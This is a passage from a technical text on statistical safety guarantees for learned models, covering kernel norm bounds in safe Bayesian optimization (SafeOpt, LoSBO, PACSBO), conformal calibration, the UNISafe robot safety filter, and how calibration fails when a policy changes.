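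Each kernel has an associated space of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The simplest functions in this space are weighted sums of bumps centred on points $x_i$. Such a function and its norm are

$$f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad \|f\|_k=\sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j)}.$$

The rest of the space consists of limits of such sums. If each bump has height 1, a single bump has norm 1, and the sum of a hundred widely spaced bumps has norm 10. Tall functions and rapidly varying ones have large norms. For the common bell-shaped kernel with width $\ell$, a function with norm $B$ has a slope of at most $B/\ell$, so bounding the norm also bounds the slope.

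Suppose the true function belongs to the space and its norm is at most $B$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all inputs and all numbers of measurements at once,

$$|f(x)-\mu_t(x)|\le\beta_t\,\sigma_t(x),\qquad \beta_t=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\big(I+K_t/\lambda\big)+2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $R$ limits the size of the noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the model assumes, and the matrix $K_t$ contains the kernel values for all pairs of measured inputs. Like the width, this bound stays valid when an optimizer picks the input.

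Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, regard membership of the space as a mild assumption, because for many kernels the space contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a bounded range. But a close approximation can have a very large norm. For example, the drag law $v^2$ does not belong to the space of the bell-shaped kernel, and the norms of functions in the space that approximate it grow without limit as the approximation improves. Most of the assumption's restrictiveness therefore comes from the norm limit $B$.

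### What happens when the norm limit is wrong

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested how $B$ affects SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a physical system by trial and error. Every setting it tries must perform above a safety threshold $h$. It starts from settings known to be safe and tries a new one only if the bounds put its performance above $h$.

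Most experiments used 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10. Fiedler and colleagues ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials per run and a permitted failure probability of 1%. They also tested their own algorithm, LoSBO, which replaces the norm limit with limits on slope and noise. In the table, a final performance of 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the best possible setting.

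| Basis for the safety decision | Runs that never started | Runs with an unsafe trial, all functions | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant multiplier $\beta=2$ | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Norm limit 2.5, too low | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Norm limit 10, correct | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Norm limit 20, too high | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
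| Slope and noise limits (LoSBO) | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With a norm limit of 2.5, the average failure rate across functions was within the permitted 1%, but on the worst function, 1,338 of the 10,000 runs tried an unsafe setting. The theorem guarantees a failure rate of at most 1% for each function separately, and an engineer has only one system, which may resemble the worst function.

As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced $\beta_t$ with a heuristic constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee.

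A very high norm limit avoids unsafe trials but can prevent the algorithm from learning anything. Suppose an untested setting has a predicted performance 0.8 above the threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If we ignore the noise term, a norm limit of $B=10$ gives an error allowance of 0.5, so the algorithm may try this setting. With $B=20$, the allowance is 1.0 and the algorithm can't try it. When no new setting qualifies, the algorithm can't collect the measurements that would narrow its bounds. Tokmak and colleagues give an example where a limit of five times the true norm leaves nothing to try.

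An engineer therefore needs a fairly accurate $B$, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive one from ordinary engineering knowledge. Exact measurements give only a lower limit on $B$, because the smallest-norm function that fits them cannot have a larger norm than the true function.

LoSBO's safety rule needs only a short proof. Suppose a trial at $x_t$ gave the result $y_t$, the noise is never larger than $E$, and a new setting satisfies $y_t-E-L\|x-x_t\|\ge h$. Then

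$$f(x)\ \ge\ f(x_t)-L\|x-x_t\|\ \ge\ y_t-E-L\|x-x_t\|\ \ge\ h.$$

This holds with certainty if $L$ and $E$ are correct. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose among settings that pass the rule, so a bad Gaussian process can waste trials but cannot cause an unsafe one.

In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated $L$ from the true functions and added a 10% margin, so the zeros in the last row do not show what happens when an engineer guesses $L$ too low. Tokmak and colleagues object that slope and noise limits are usually unknown too, and that estimating a slope limit is about as hard as estimating a norm. The objection is fair if the data are the only source of information. An engineer also cannot estimate $L$ from trials here, because the trials must already be safe. The case for LoSBO depends on applications where physics or simulation supplies the limit.

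### Estimating the norm from data

In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) try to learn $B$ during the trials. They train a neural network on artificial functions with known norms. The network estimates the norm of the true function from the norm of the current prediction $\mu_t$ and from how densely the measurements cover the range.

The guarantee comes from a separate check. The algorithm generates $q$ random functions $\rho_j$ that fit the measurements up to noise but differ elsewhere, and it tests whether the network's estimate satisfies

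$$B\ \ge\ \frac1q\sum_{j=1}^q\|\rho_j\|_k+(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2q}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the smallest and largest norms the random functions can have. By Hoeffding's inequality, the right-hand side is at least the expected norm of the random functions, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Tokmak and colleagues then assume that the true norm is no larger than this expected norm.

In an example with a true norm of 1, the check required a $B$ of at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The estimate therefore becomes less conservative as data accumulate. But Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, especially when the true norm is very large, there are few measurements, and the user has allowed only small coefficients in the random functions. In that case, an accurate network may still give a sensible estimate, but without a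 guarantee.

The 2025 successor assumes that the true function's norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution, so the true norm is equally likely to have any rank among them, like the truth among the members of an ideal ensemble. With 1,000 random functions, Tokmak and colleagues can discard just under 80 of the largest norms and use the largest remaining one as $B$. With 99% confidence, this $B$ has a 90% probability of being at least as large as the true norm. The Gaussian-process bound adds another 1% chance of failure, so a whole run is safe with a probability of at least 89%. The guarantee therefore allows an error rate of up to 11%, while a long safety proof may need one in a million.

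The estimate was too low for two of the 200 artificial functions used to test it, well within the permitted 10%. But these functions were built from random sums of bumps, much like the comparison functions, so the test is weak evidence about physical systems. In a test on a real pendulum, all 30 trials used to tune the controller were safe.

Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that generating random functions means choosing a prior, because nobody can sample from the distribution that produced the true function. Instead of guessing $B$, the engineer has to guess what typical functions look like. For the vehicle, random functions fitted to measurements below $v=1$ would be the same whether the drag curve stays straight or bends upwards at higher speeds, and so would the estimated norm.

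### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration requires no assumption about the shape of the true function. It multiplies an ensemble's spread by a factor chosen from errors on held-out data. For each of $n$ held-out cases, with outcome $y_i$, mean prediction $\mu(x_i)$ and standard deviation across members $\sigma(x_i)$, the engineer calculates a score:

$$r_i=\frac{\|y_i-\mu(x_i)\|}{\sigma(x_i)}.$$

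To cover a share $1-\alpha$ of new outcomes, the engineer takes the $k$-th smallest score as the multiplier $q$, with $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. The calibrated set at a new input $x$ contains every outcome within $q\,\sigma(x)$ of $\mu(x)$.

The guarantee follows from the ranking argument for ideal ensembles, applied to cases instead of members. If the new case is exchangeable with the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take each of the $n+1$ places in the sorted list, with ties broken at random. The outcome lies in the set whenever the score takes one of the first $k$ places, so

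$$P\big(\|y-\mu(x)\|\le q\,\sigma(x)\big)\ \ge\ \frac{k}{n+1}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

The proof does not involve a hypothesis class, so the guarantee does not need realizability, although a poor spread makes the sets wide.

An engineer who controls how the cases arise can establish exchangeability more easily than realizability, by choosing the held-out cases at random from the situations the system will face. The engineer can also compare the new inputs with the old ones before seeing any outcomes, and a clear difference refutes exchangeability.

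Like a PAC guarantee, this one holds only on average over cases. It also needs a lot of data, because $k$ cannot exceed $n$. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 held-out cases, and an error rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999.

The steps of a single recording are not exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before. Engineers can instead calculate one score per recording, such as the largest score at any step. The calibrated sets then contain the whole trajectory with probability at least $1-\alpha$, but each recording counts as only one case. With nine calibration recordings, the number Singh used for the per-horizon factors, the guaranteed probability cannot exceed 90%.

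For the drag model $0.75v$ with a posterior standard deviation of $0.01v$, suppose the engineer has many exact held-out measurements at evenly spaced speeds up to 1. The score at speed $v$ is

$$\frac{|v^2-0.75v|}{0.01v}=100\,|v-0.75|,$$

and 95% of the scores are below 70. The calibrated interval $0.75v\pm0.7v$ does contain the true drag at 95% of the speeds in this range. At $v=3$ it runs from 0.15 to 4.35, which misses 9. Even the largest possible score, 75, would extend it only to 4.5.

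### Calibrated disagreement in a robot's safety filter

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, apply conformal calibration to world models that compress camera images into a code. They start with a simulated car that has to avoid two regions, one of which it never entered in the training data. When the world model predicted a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place, so a safety check based on such predictions would approve the drive.

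Their filter, UNISafe, uses an ensemble to detect such jumps. Each member predicts a bell curve over the next code, given the current code and the action. The filter measures disagreement as

$$u=H\Big(\frac1M\sum_m p_m\Big)-\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m),$$

where $p_m$ is member $m$'s predicted distribution and $H$ a form of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all members predict the same distribution, $u$ is zero no matter how much noise they predict. Measuring disagreement about the transition is important because the predicted code may look perfectly familiar after the jump.

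Seo and colleagues then set a threshold for $u$ by taking a high quantile of $u$ within each held-out trajectory and applying conformal calibration across trajectories. The filter counts any transition above the threshold as a failure, alongside known failures such as a toppled tower. Inside the world model, they compute which codes still allow the robot to avoid both types of failure, and train a fallback policy to avoid them. While the robot runs, the filter replaces a proposed action with the fallback action if the proposed action would leave too little margin.

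This computation records the worst moment on each predicted path, so one transition with high disagreement is enough to reject the path even if all later predictions look normal. In the experiments by Berger and colleagues, disagreement fell as predictions drifted towards familiar codes. UNISafe can handle such a drift if disagreement exceeds the threshold at least once on the path.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter on three camera-based tasks in simulation and on a Franka robot arm. In one task, a person steered the arm while playing Jenga. They report that the filter reliably prevented failures even though the training data covered only some of the hazards, and that it intervened early and guided the robot back to familiar behaviour.

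The conformal guarantee, however, covers only false alarms. Transitions like those in the training data stay below the threshold with a chosen probability, provided the calibration trajectories are independent draws from the training distribution. The guarantee does not limit how many unfamiliar transitions also stay below the threshold, or how wrong the model is about them. An ensemble of five identical copies of one network would satisfy it, because $u$ would always be zero and the filter would never raise an alarm. Seo and colleagues could not calibrate on unfamiliar transitions because they had no examples. Protection against unknown hazards therefore still depends on the ensemble members disagreeing wherever the model is badly wrong.

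### When a new policy changes the states

Even a calibrated bound on the error itself can fail once an agent optimizes its policy. Suppose the old policy crossed a wet floor in 5% of runs, and the 95% sets failed on exactly those runs. The world model does not represent the slippery surface, so it predicts that the wet floor is a fast shortcut. An optimized policy takes the shortcut every time, and coverage falls from 95% to zero, even though the floor, the ensemble and the multiplier have not changed. The coverage proof no longer applies because it assumes that a new score is equally likely to take each place in the sorted list of calibration scores.

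Recalibrating on runs of the new policy restores the guarantee until the agent optimizes again, but those runs have to take place before the guarantee holds.

If the engineer knows both policies, reweighting the old recordings is an alternative. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state times the probabilities of each action under the policy and each next state under the true dynamics. If only the policy changes, everything except the action probabilities cancels in the ratio of new to old:

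$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The engineer weights each held-out trajectory by $w$ when choosing the multiplier, and includes the weight of the new trajectory. This restores the coverage guarantee without knowing the true dynamics, but it can require far more data. If the old policy chose between two actions at random and the new one always picks one of them, only one in 1,024 recordings matches the new policy for ten steps, and about one in $10^{15}$ for 50 steps. If the new policy takes actions that the old one never took, weighting doesn't help.

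Another option is to limit how much the policy changes. If the probabilities of any set of actions differ by at most $\epsilon$ between the two policies in every state, the probabilities of any set of $T$-step trajectories differ by at most $T\epsilon$. Coverage is then at least

$$1-\alpha-T\epsilon.$$

For 100 steps and $\epsilon=0.0001$, a 95% guarantee drops to 94%. The engineer can enforce this limit by following the new policy with probability $\epsilon$ at each step and the old one otherwise. Improvement will be slow because each small change requires new recordings before the next. Both methods also assume that the dynamics stay the same, so worn tyres or a new floor would invalidate them.

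### Bounding the model's discrepancy

An engineer can also keep an imperfect model $f$ and make an assumption about its error. The engineer writes the true law as $f^*(x)=f(x)+\delta(x)$, as O'Hagan did for his machine, and assumes a limit on the slope or norm of the discrepancy $\delta$. If the model is good, $\delta$ varies much less than $f^*$, so the bound is tighter than one based on limiting $f^*$ directly.

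Suppose the engineer has the model $0.9v^2$. The discrepancy is then $0.1v^2$, which equals 0.1 at $v=1$ and has a slope of at most 0.6 up to $v=3$. It can therefore change by at most $2\times0.6=1.2$ between $v=1$ and $v=3$. The model predicts 8.1 at $v=3$, and adding the discrepancy at $v=1$ gives 8.2, so the true drag must be within 1.2 of 8.2, between 7.0 and 9.4. A slope limit on the drag itself gave an interval from −11 to 13.

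But the engineer has to know the limit of 0.6 on how quickly the model gets worse at untested speeds. The steepest slope of the discrepancy at the measured speeds is only 0.2. Using that value would give an interval from 7.8 to 8.6, which misses the true drag of 9.
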